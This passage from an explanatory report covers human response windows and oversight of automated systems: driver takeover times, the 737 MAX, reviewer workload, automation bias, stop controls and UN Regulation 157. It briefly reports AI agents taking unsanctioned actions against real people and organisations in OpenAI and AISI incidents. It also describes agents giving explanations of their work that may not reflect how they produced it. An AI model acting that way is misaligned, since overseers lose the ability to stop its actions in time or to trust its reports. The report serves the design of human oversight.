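The gain peaks at about 25 minutes, when one review in ten is still late. With a longer window, the added delay would outweigh the benefit of including the slowest reviews. If mistakes were more harmful, so that a timely review was worth ten times as much, the best window would be about 48 minutes. This is less than twice as long because nearly 99% of reviews would finish by then, leaving little to gain from waiting longer. These figures apply only if the aim is to maximise the average gain. Where a single mistake could be ruinous, a company should decide what proportion of late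 reviews it can tolerate and set the window accordingly.

### Drivers and pilots

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers resume control from an automated system. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. The spread also grew with the average, as it would under the time-reliability formula with a constant σ.

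Several of these conditions make an experiment a poor guide to ordinary use. A volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen, may have practised, and often faces an imminent crash. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers with no other task took a median of about 4.6 seconds, and the slowest took nearly 26. A reading task raised the median to about 6.1 seconds. A system designed around the 2.7-second average would have given most of these drivers too little time, and even the ten seconds allowed by the UN regulation on automated lane keeping would have been too short for the slowest. Studies usually stop measuring takeover time when the driver touches the controls or begins to steer or brake, so it also doesn't show whether she understood what was happening.

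Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known case of a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond. Its MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted on a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and false readings triggered it before the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended stabiliser movement and promptly counteract it with the controls and, if necessary, the cut-out switches.

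The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. It found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure behind it. On the real flights, the false reading also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The Board recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts a failure can cause.

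*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a US House committee, later gave a more direct comparison. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. One pilot's time is little evidence of how response times vary, but it was a reason to measure more of them. MCAS acted without notice, so the pilots had no response window in the strict sense and had to stop a movement already under way. But the mistake in Boeing's tests could affect the estimate for any window. Boeing measured the response to an isolated fault, while the real fault also caused several distractions. The NRC likewise tells analysts to allow extra time when a fire sets off false alarms, because operators must work out which ones to ignore.

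### Workload

So far the reviewer has had one case at a time. Suppose the payment company has three reviewers and each case takes four minutes. Together they can handle 45 cases an hour. If the software flags 50, the queue grows by five cases an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 40 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait about 53 minutes before anybody opens it.

A reviewer who has 25 minutes to answer a case and needs four minutes to review it must open it within 21 minutes. The wait exceeds 21 minutes a little over three hours into the shift. If the reviewers take cases in order and don't skip those that have expired, every answer from then on comes too late to prevent anything, though they are as busy as before. If they skipped the expired cases, they could answer about 45 of every 50 in time, and the other five would go ahead without review. Lengthening the window to an hour would only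 delay the problem until about the end of the shift, because the company would still be five cases an hour short of capacity.

Delays begin well before the load reaches 45 cases an hour, because cases don't arrive evenly. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and take four minutes on average, with wide variation.

| Cases per hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait | Cases waiting over 21 minutes |
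|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 2 min | 0.2% |
| 40 | 89% | 10 min | 14% |
| 44 | 98% | 58 min | 68% |

At 40 cases an hour, one case in seven waits too long, even though the desk looks adequately staffed. For the window to work, a manager has to leave reviewers idle for part of the day, which is hard to defend in a budget. Sudden surges are worse. If a faulty update schedules 4,000 suspensions for the same moment, three reviewers can decide only 18 of them in 25 minutes. In that case, limiting how many actions the software may schedule at once would help more than a longer window.

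NUREG-1852, the NRC's guidance on manual actions after fires at nuclear plants, addresses workload by advising that anyone who may have to perform such an action should have no other duties during the fire, such as serving in the fire brigade. When one operator has several actions to perform in different places, analysts must assume they happen one after another and add up the times, including the walks between them. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't count a reviewer as available if she also answers customer calls.

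Too little work can slow people down as well. The FAA warns that operators who take no active part in running an automated system may understand less of what it is doing and take longer to respond in an emergency. It also warns that interruptions during a busy period can delay the response to a fault. A reviewer who sees one real case a week, or one every minute, may therefore need a longer window than her training results suggest.

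### Late notice

The point of no return often depends on when the event began, so any delay in detection reduces the time a person has to respond. In a reactor, a water tank may drain for an hour before the low-level alarm sounds, leaving the operators only the rest of the system time window. A fire may also grow before anyone detects it, so the NRC has analysts consider early, undetected growth when they estimate the time available, and generally use the shortest estimate that the conditions support. The NRC's later guidelines add that operators working through several procedures at once will reach the relevant step later, so analysts should assume a longer delay.

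If a fault in the payment company's messaging system holds the notice until 10:20, the reviewer has eight minutes before the 10:28 cut-off instead of 25, although company policy is to give her half an hour. The company can fix this by starting the countdown when the message arrives or when she opens it. But it can't postpone a deadline set by outside events, such as a fire or a thief already emptying an account. Then the only way to give her more time is to detect the problem faster.

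If the system sends no notice, people have to discover the action themselves, and the harm may be complete before they do. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not identify what its AI agents had done on 11–13 July until 20 July, a week after the last chance to stop them.

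## What the person needs in order to use the window

To use a response window, a reviewer needs notice, usable information, the authority to refuse, and a control that keeps the decision from taking effect. Even with plenty of time, she may be unable to stop a mistake if the message doesn't reach her or leaves out the one fact that matters, if her manager discourages cancellations, or if the cancel button doesn't affect the system that carries out the suspension.

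The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its four conditions come from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give operators a means of intervening, and the operators need enough information to evaluate its decisions, the agency to override them, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to reduce the risk to the people affected. The list omits notice, without which a response window can't open, although the EDPS recommends elsewhere that interfaces alert operators promptly. Intentions belong with authority, because an employer's targets influence both.

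Small weaknesses in several conditions can combine into a large one. The earlier cost figures assumed that the payment company's reviewer catches 60% of the software's errors. That could happen if 95% of notices reach her, she finishes 90% of those reviews in time, she recognises 80% of the errors she reviews, she feels free to cancel in 90% of those cases, and the button works 98% of the time. Multiplying the five figures gives 60%. Training that let her recognise every error she reviews would raise the share she catches only to 75%.

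### Notice

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

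| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second hold on braking, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
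| 0.2 | Ends the hold, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it often treated her as stationary. It detected her more than four seconds before it predicted a collision.

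Uber had added the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During the hold, the software would check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator would take control. Uber relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when the hold began. The hold took up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained.

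An alert at the start of the hold might still have come too late. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator took control three seconds after the software alerted her that it was disengaging. This is only one observation, but three seconds is more than twice the time she would have had before the crash. She needed either an earlier warning or a car that would brake without her.

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted a collision-avoidance system that could warn the driver and brake, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product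 and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the lack of an earlier alert is only part of the explanation. The Board also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. An alert is most useful to someone who has stopped watching, but Uber's came only a fifth of a second before impact.

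Like OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a late discovery in July 2026. On 28 July, its staff detected unusual data transfers during a routine test of agents' hacking skills. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, and the institute counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but had no notice of the actions before they took effect.

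### Usable information

Suppose the fraud reviewer receives a message that gives a 98% probability of fraud and cites "unusual sales pattern" as the reason. She can agree or disagree, but she has no way to check. If the message included the shop's recent orders and a link to its website, she might see that the owner had just started a half-price sale.

The EDPS recommends giving operators a confidence score and a clear rationale for each decision, but warns that explanations can make people too trusting. It describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, some of them with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Other research the EDPS cites found that explanations can reduce overreliance,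 particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. Explanations therefore have to be tested with the people who will use them.

Good evidence doesn't guarantee an independent judgement either. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, which the EDPS also describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong, even though they had the images in front of them.

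This is automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, group its causes as technical, psychological, social and normative, and note that they can interact. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it is awkward to give providers this duty, because they build the system but the bias appears where another organisation uses it. For example, a vendor could add a warning to the fraud software, but the payment company could give its reviewer so many cases that she had no time to heed it.

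They also explain that the bias is difficult to prove because an investigator would need to know what the person would have decided without it, and many decisions have no clear right answer. If the reviewer approves a wrongful suspension, she may have deferred to the software, or she may have studied the evidence and reached the same mistaken conclusion.

AI agents create a further problem because they can write the material that people use to check them. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) describes a coding agent that finds a security flaw, writes a patch and asks a human reviewer to approve it. The agent may explain convincingly why the patch works, but its explanation may not reflect how it produced the patch. A human colleague will often admit to being unsure, whereas an AI system tends to sound equally confident whether or not it has good grounds.

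Dykstra recommends separating the evidence from the agent's own account of it. For instance, the reviewer could see the results of tests that the agent didn't write and couldn't change. The paper also recommends stating what remains unknown. These proposals come from a conceptual argument rather than an experiment, so it's unclear how much they would improve a reviewer's decisions or lengthen each review.

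### Keeping the reviewer's attention

People also become less vigilant when errors are rare. Airport security partly solves this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. At unpredictable moments, the system inserts a fictional weapon or other threat into the X-ray images a screener is checking. The screener must respond and then finds out whether she was right. This keeps her engaged and shows how many threats she catches.

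The payment company could do the same with wrongful suspensions. If it slipped 20 of them into the reviewer's normal work and she cancelled 12, its best estimate of her catch rate would be 60%. A test this small leaves a wide margin of error, from about 36% to 81% at the 95% confidence level. But that whole range is above the 25% catch rate at which the window breaks even in the earlier calculation, so even 20 test cases would be enough to suggest that the window was worthwhile. The test cases would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, which may be harder to spot than invented ones.

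A second reviewer can also help. The EDPS uses the term "four-eyes principle" for having two people assess the same decision. If they work in sequence, the second can examine the first one's reasoning but may be swayed by it. Their judgements are more independent if they work in parallel without seeing each other's answers.

With the earlier figures, two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors independently, and can each cancel a suspension alone, would together catch 84%, but they would also cancel nearly 10% of correct suspensions instead of 5%. The gain per flagged shop, before the cost of delay, would rise from $502 to about $649, so the second review would be worth up to $147. It would be worth much less if both reviewers read the same misleading message, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

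### Whether enforced waiting helps

If a reviewer clicks "approve" after two seconds, the company could disable the button for half a minute, but she might not use the time to think.

According to the review of past work in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), well-designed delays can help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and rely on it less. But in one study it describes, which used coloured highlights to slow readers down, people skimmed the text when there was too little friction and found it a burden when there was too much.

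Their own experiment tested a different kind of delay. They had 240 people use a chatbot for writing tasks or for advice, and made each person wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began to appear. The length of the wait had no clear effect on actions such as sending prompts and copying text. But people who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did, and many participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

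This result suggests that if the fraud software shows a spinning wheel for 20 seconds before it proposes a suspension, the reviewer may trust the proposal more without examining it more closely. But Tan and colleagues made people wait for an answer, whereas a response window makes the system wait for a person, and their participants had no harmful action to approve or cancel. The experiment therefore can't show whether a pause between a proposal and its approval would improve a reviewer's judgement.

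The case is stronger for giving the reviewer something to do during the pause. The EDPS suggests that auditors check whether people should make an initial judgement before they see the system's output, as some radiologists do when working with AI. The fraud reviewer could look at a shop's orders, record whether she would suspend it, and only then see the software's recommendation. The record would also show how often she changed her mind to agree with the software. However, this step would take more time.

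More time still helps when the window is very short. The EDPS cites research in aviation and other fields that found time pressure can worsen automation bias, because people are less likely to look for evidence against the computer's answer. It also describes social media moderators who have only seconds to judge material that an automated system has flagged, some of it violent or abusive. A longer window would remove one obstacle to careful review, but the moderators would also need a smaller caseload and better working conditions.

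### Authority to refuse

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers at the job centres were supposed to supervise the system and could override its classifications. But the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in one of those offices might have known a classification was wrong and had the means to change it, but not been free to do so.

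Sometimes the overseers have no formal power. When the pandemic disrupted school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so its members could object but couldn't stop the grades from taking effect.

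Authority can also fail because of what an employer rewards. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the figures didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review. Managers had set targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, because staff could in theory have overridden the system but had little reason to protect the people receiving the notices.

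A large experiment suggests that people may follow their employer's interests even without such targets. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions, in an experiment the EDPS also describes. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A fraud reviewer whose employer cares mostly about stopping theft might similarly let doubtful suspensions go ahead.

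Even a sensible-looking performance measure can discourage her from using the window. In the earlier example, about four in five of her cancellations were mistakes, so a manager might reasonably tell her to cancel only when she was sure. If she then made no mistaken cancellations but caught only 30% of the software's errors instead of 60%, her record would look perfect, but the gain from the window would fall from $352 to $150 per flagged shop. The company should judge her by the harm she prevents and the losses she allows, which requires checking the suspensions she approved as well as those she cancelled.

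In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised teams to decide, before they deploy an AI agent, who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The Polish case shows that the person named also needs to know when she is expected to intervene, and that her manager will accept it if she does. The EDPS adds that operators can exercise real agency only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system.

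### A control that reaches the effect

Uber's operator in Tempe could disengage the software immediately by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. Stopping a software agent can be more complicated, because its work is often spread across several systems. One program may run on the company's computers, send requests to an AI model in a data centre, and pass instructions to a bank or a customer database.

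On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC published interim advice on agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by cutting the agent's access to the network and to the infrastructure that runs its model. It also advises them to track the access keys and logged-in sessions an agent holds, because these determine how much damage it could do. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace this advice.

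Stopping the agent may not cancel instructions it has already sent. An opinion article in Gulf News that discusses the NCSC's advice gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. After stopping the agent, the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, complete or still possible to stop.

Suppose an agent has to pay 200 suppliers. By 10:05 it has sent 60 payment instructions to the bank, which will carry them out at noon. An employee notices that the agent has used an old list of account numbers and presses "stop". The agent sends no more instructions, so the other 140 payments aren't made, but the bank still makes the first 60 at noon. The employee may believe that pressing "stop" at 10:05 solved the problem.

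The point of no return depends on both the action and the control available to the person. If the employee can only stop the agent, the point of no return for each payment is when the agent sends the instruction. If she can also recall instructions from the bank, the point of no return is noon, which gives her almost two more hours. Cutting the agent's network access might make things worse if the company needs the same connection to recall the payments, so recalls should have a separate connection.

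A simpler solution is to hold the payment instructions inside the company until the window closes. The agent would prepare all 200 payments, and the employee would review the list during that time. This also delays the correct payments, and it works only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank, such as its own login details.

Stopping partway can also leave records inconsistent. If the agent was moving a customer's data from one database to another, a sudden halt might leave half the data in each. Gulf News recommends that businesses check unfinished transactions and correct records before they restart, and that they use independent tests to check whether staff can contain a problem. For the payment agent, one test would be to send a small payment to an account the company owns, press "stop", and see whether the money arrives.

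### Measuring the reviewer's influence

A window can formally meet all these conditions even when the person contributes almost nothing to the outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to measure that contribution, which they call causal responsibility and distinguish from the person's assigned role. A reviewer whose approval is required for every suspension has an important role, but she has no causal responsibility if she approves whatever the software recommends.

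The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. In the simplest case, the software recommends one of two options and the person chooses between them. If X is her choice and Y is the recommendation, her responsibility is

H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about her choice before the recommendation is known, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The score is 0 if the recommendation always determines her choice, since no uncertainty remains, and 1, or 100%, if her choice is independent of it.

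Suppose the fraud software now sends the reviewer every doubtful shop, and recommends suspending half of them and clearing the other half. She follows both kinds of recommendation equally often. Her score then depends on how often she agrees:

| Recommendations she follows | Responsibility score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a system that helps Spanish police assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If those recommendations had been evenly split between two options, the officers' score would have been about 29%. But the score would be the same whether the officers deferred to the system or checked each case and found that the system was usually right.

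The score also doesn't measure whether the person's influence is good. A reviewer who ignored the evidence and tossed a coin would get 100%. One who rarely intervened could get a low score and still be very valuable. Suppose the software recommends suspending 50 shops out of 100, and a reviewer cancels only one suspension, which saves an honest shop from a $50,000 loss. Her score is about 7%, although her work is worth $500 per case on average. A low score is a reason to investigate further, but it alone doesn't justify removing the reviewer.

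In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Participants classified items with help from automated systems of varying ability. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the participants' actual influence on the results and how much influence they thought they had. The exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a very good system. They relied on the system less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

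This exception matters for anyone who wants to raise a reviewer's score. The reviewer could raise it by overruling the software more often, but if she is less accurate than the software, the decisions may get worse. It would be better to give her information the software lacks, so that her disagreements are more likely to be right.

The original paper applies the model to autonomous weapons and concludes that humans often contribute little even when they have major functions. Douer and Meyer therefore consider broad policies of keeping "humans in the loop" misleading as a guide to design. Their model has serious limitations for a response window because it assumes that the characteristics of the human and the machine are known and don't change, and it leaves out time.

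Scoring the final outcome instead of the reviewer's choice accounts for late answers. If she follows 80% of the recommendations and always answers in time, her score is 72%. If half her answers arrive too late and the software carries out its own recommendation in those cases, the outcome matches the recommendation 90% of the time. Her score falls to 47%, even though she makes the same decisions.

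## What the system does when no one answers

If the payment company's reviewer hasn't answered by the point of no return, the system follows its default on expiry. It can carry out the proposed action, cancel it, move to a safe state, or hold the action and pass it to someone else. Each choice rests on an estimate of the harm from a wrong action and the harm from a missed one, even if nobody has written that estimate down.

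### Four defaults

Carrying out the action, as a veto window does, makes sense if most proposals are right and mistakes are easy to undo, or if further delay would do serious harm. Cancelling it, as an approval gate does, makes sense only if it is acceptable to leave things as they are. The company can leave a refund unpaid if the customer can request it again tomorrow, but it can't ignore an instruction to close a leaking valve.

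A safe state, such as a block on a shop's withdrawals, is one that limits the harm whether the proposal was right or wrong. This default works only if such a state exists and the shop can stay in it for a while without much harm.

Passing the action on to another person works only if there is time to wait and someone else is available. That person may not answer either, so the company still needs to carry out the action, cancel it or move to a safe state if no one in the chain responds.

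Suppose the software proposes 10,000 suspensions, 2% of them are wrong, and 15% of the response windows go unanswered. The default then decides 1,500 cases. Carrying out all 1,500 suspensions would let 30 wrong ones through, while cancelling them would block 1,470 correct ones.

The table uses the earlier figures of $50,000 for suspending an honest shop and $2,000 for leaving a fraudulent one open. Blocking withdrawals is assumed to cost an honest shop $1,000 and to prevent 90% of the fraud. If the company passes the cases to a second reviewer, she gets another half hour, answers 85% of them and is as accurate as the first reviewer. The software suspends the shops she doesn't get to.

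| Default | Loss from honest shops | Loss from fraudulent shops | Extra delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | $1,500,000 | None | None | $1,500,000 |
| Cancel | None | $2,940,000 | None | $2,940,000 |
| Safe state | $30,000 | $294,000 | None | $324,000 |
| Hold and pass on | $735,000 | $125,000 | $225,000 | $1,085,000 |

The safe state is clearly preferable here, but only because blocking withdrawals is effective and does little harm. If the block kept an honest shopkeeper from paying her suppliers for a month, it might hurt her almost as much as a suspension, so someone still has to review each case and lift the block.

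Suppose the company has to choose between carrying out the suspensions and cancelling them. There are 49 correct suspensions for every wrong one, so cancelling is better only if a wrong suspension does more than 49 times as much harm as a missed fraud. Here it does 25 times as much harm, so the company should carry them out. If 4% of the suspensions were wrong instead of 2%, the threshold would fall to 24 times, and cancelling would be slightly better.

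This calculation assumes that the software is as accurate in the unanswered cases as in the others, but it may not be. A faulty update that flagged thousands of honest shops at once would also swamp the reviewers. Most of those windows would expire, and carrying out proposals by default would suspend nearly all the shops. The company could guard against this by switching to a hold whenever the number of proposals is unusually high. If the system cancelled proposals by default, a gang that knew this could set off hundreds of false alarms and hope that its own case expired among them.

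### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is probably the fullest published specification of what a machine must do when a person doesn't respond. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a barrier separates opposing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations' treaty record. It originally limited speed to 60 km/h, but the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h.

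The driver gets a takeover request rather than a veto window, but the same problem arises if she doesn't answer. Cancelling is not an option, because a car that stopped controlling itself at 130 km/h would crash.

The regulation requires the car to check whether the driver could take over before it needs her to. Its sensors check that she is in her seat with her belt fastened, and they look for signs that she is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If the car has not detected at least two such signs within the last 30 seconds, it must treat her as unavailable and warn her immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must demand that she take over.

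Other events also trigger this "transition demand". For a planned event, such as the exit from a motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. It must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

The table shows what happens if the driver of a car travelling at 130 km/h doesn't respond. The last time in the table is based on the assumption that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the strongest braking normally intended for this stop under the regulation.

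| Time since the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and suspends any film or game on its built-in screens |
| By 4 s | Escalates the warning, with vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimum-risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill |

The car would cover about 520 metres in this time, so it would have to issue a demand for a planned exit at least that far ahead.

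The ten seconds are a minimum, and the car must keep driving throughout them. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. The driver can have ten seconds to respond only because the car can deal with hazards in the meantime, and an unplanned hazard can be much closer than ten seconds away. The regulation requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about four seconds at that speed. If a stationary vehicle is that far ahead, the car has to brake for it without waiting for the driver.

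The regulation is also strict about what counts as a response. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system may hand over control only after confirming that she is attentive, for instance by checking that she is looking at the road ahead. She can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. There is usually no comparable check on a reviewer's attention, even when she clicks "approve" after two seconds.

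The minimum-risk manoeuvre is a safe-state default. The car must stop wherever best reduces the risk in the circumstances, which might be the hard shoulder. A car that can't change lanes stops in its own lane, and the regulation limits such cars to 60 km/h. The driver can still take over while the car is braking. After the car stops, the system switches itself off, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

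Stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous, so "minimum risk" is a more accurate name for the manoeuvre than "safe". But the manoeuvre makes the length of the window less critical. The takeover studies found that some drivers need more than ten seconds. A driver who needs 15 will take over a car that is already slowing down instead of one that nobody is driving.

If the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the car may begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre without waiting. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures qualify, so the bypass is governed in at least that respect.

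The car doesn't wait for the driver before an emergency manoeuvre either. It must perform one when a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as a collision that the car can avoid only by braking at 5 m/s² or more. The car may brake as hard as it can, swerve, or do both. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, but it travels 45 metres in the 2.7 seconds that drivers take on average to resume control, so a demand to take over would come too late. Uber's test car in Tempe, by contrast, delayed braking for a second after predicting a collision.

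During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the driver's attempt to switch the system off until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or ignore her steering or pedal input if that input would cause an imminent collision. The system carries on driving after an emergency manoeuvre, unlike after a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

### What the car must record

Regulation 157 requires the car to store certain events with the date, the time to within a second, and the software version:

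- activation of the system, and deactivation with the method the driver used
- each transition demand and its cause, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver
- any weakening or suppression of the driver's input
- the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre
- the start of each minimum-risk manoeuvre
- severe failures and detected collisions
- certain lane changes

The recorder's data must survive a crash of the severity used in standard impact tests, and the manufacturer must protect them against tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A footnote mentions a proposal for the memory to hold 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. The driver can't activate lane keeping unless the recorder is working.

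These entries would show an investigator that the car issued a takeover demand at 14:03:10 and began to stop at 14:03:20, but not whether the driver was asleep or looking for her glasses. The timestamps are also rather coarse for such short intervals. If each can be off by a second, a recorded gap of ten seconds could have been as short as eight.

### The newer UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted much broader rules that include fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet binding. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object to the draft, which will become Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of them do. It could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

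Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the draft also covers cars that require a driver to resume control in some situations. An unanswered demand to take over is still a problem for those cars. A driverless vehicle may have nobody on board who could answer, so it has to reach a safe state on its own.

The new rules also change how systems are approved. They depend more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests, the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This could suit a robotaxi and a motorway lorry better than one fixed sequence, but outsiders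 may find it harder to compare how two manufacturers handle a missing response.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposal from May to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the draft's tables. The proposed term better fits a car that has stopped in a traffic lane, where the risk is reduced but may not be minimal.

A separate set of global rules that countries can choose to adopt may produce better records. A proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require vehicles to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, whereas Regulation 157 does not require images. According to the Council of the EU, Regulation 157 was up for amendment at the June session, so manufacturers should check the current text before relying on the 2023 figures.

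### Time limits for AI agents

An AI agent that wants to make a payment or delete a database can usually wait much longer for a human response than a car can. The main risk is that it waits forever. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists approval steps without a time limit as a common mistake, because the agent stalls whenever the reviewer is away. AWS recommends setting a time limit and, if no one answers by then, messaging a second reviewer, referring the decision to management or using a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the operation.

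Developers have to build much of the timeout handling themselves. In AWS's workflow service, a task pauses until the approval application returns a token. The developer sets a time limit for the token and writes the branch that runs if the token doesn't arrive in time. With two of the approval methods for AWS's Bedrock agents, there is no time limit or escalation unless the customer's own application provides it.

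The infrastructure can also impose a time limit that the developer didn't choose. AWS warns that if an agent's program waits for a reviewer in a way that stops it from answering the platform's routine checks that it is still running, the platform ends the session after 15 minutes. If the developer had planned to give the reviewer an hour, the session would end 45 minutes early, and the reviewer might approve an action when no agent is running to perform it.

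*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from Cloudflare, which also hosts AI agents, describes support for approvals that can wait for months or longer. Its expense-claim example sets a limit of seven days, and a code comment gives the choice on expiry as "escalate or auto-reject". A separate example schedules a reminder after four hours and a referral to a manager after 24 hours.

These examples do less than their labels suggest. When the seven days run out, the code reports "escalating to manager" and then stops with an error. The reminder and the referral each only write a line to a log. Developers still have to add the code that contacts someone. Its omission is understandable in a short example but easy to miss.

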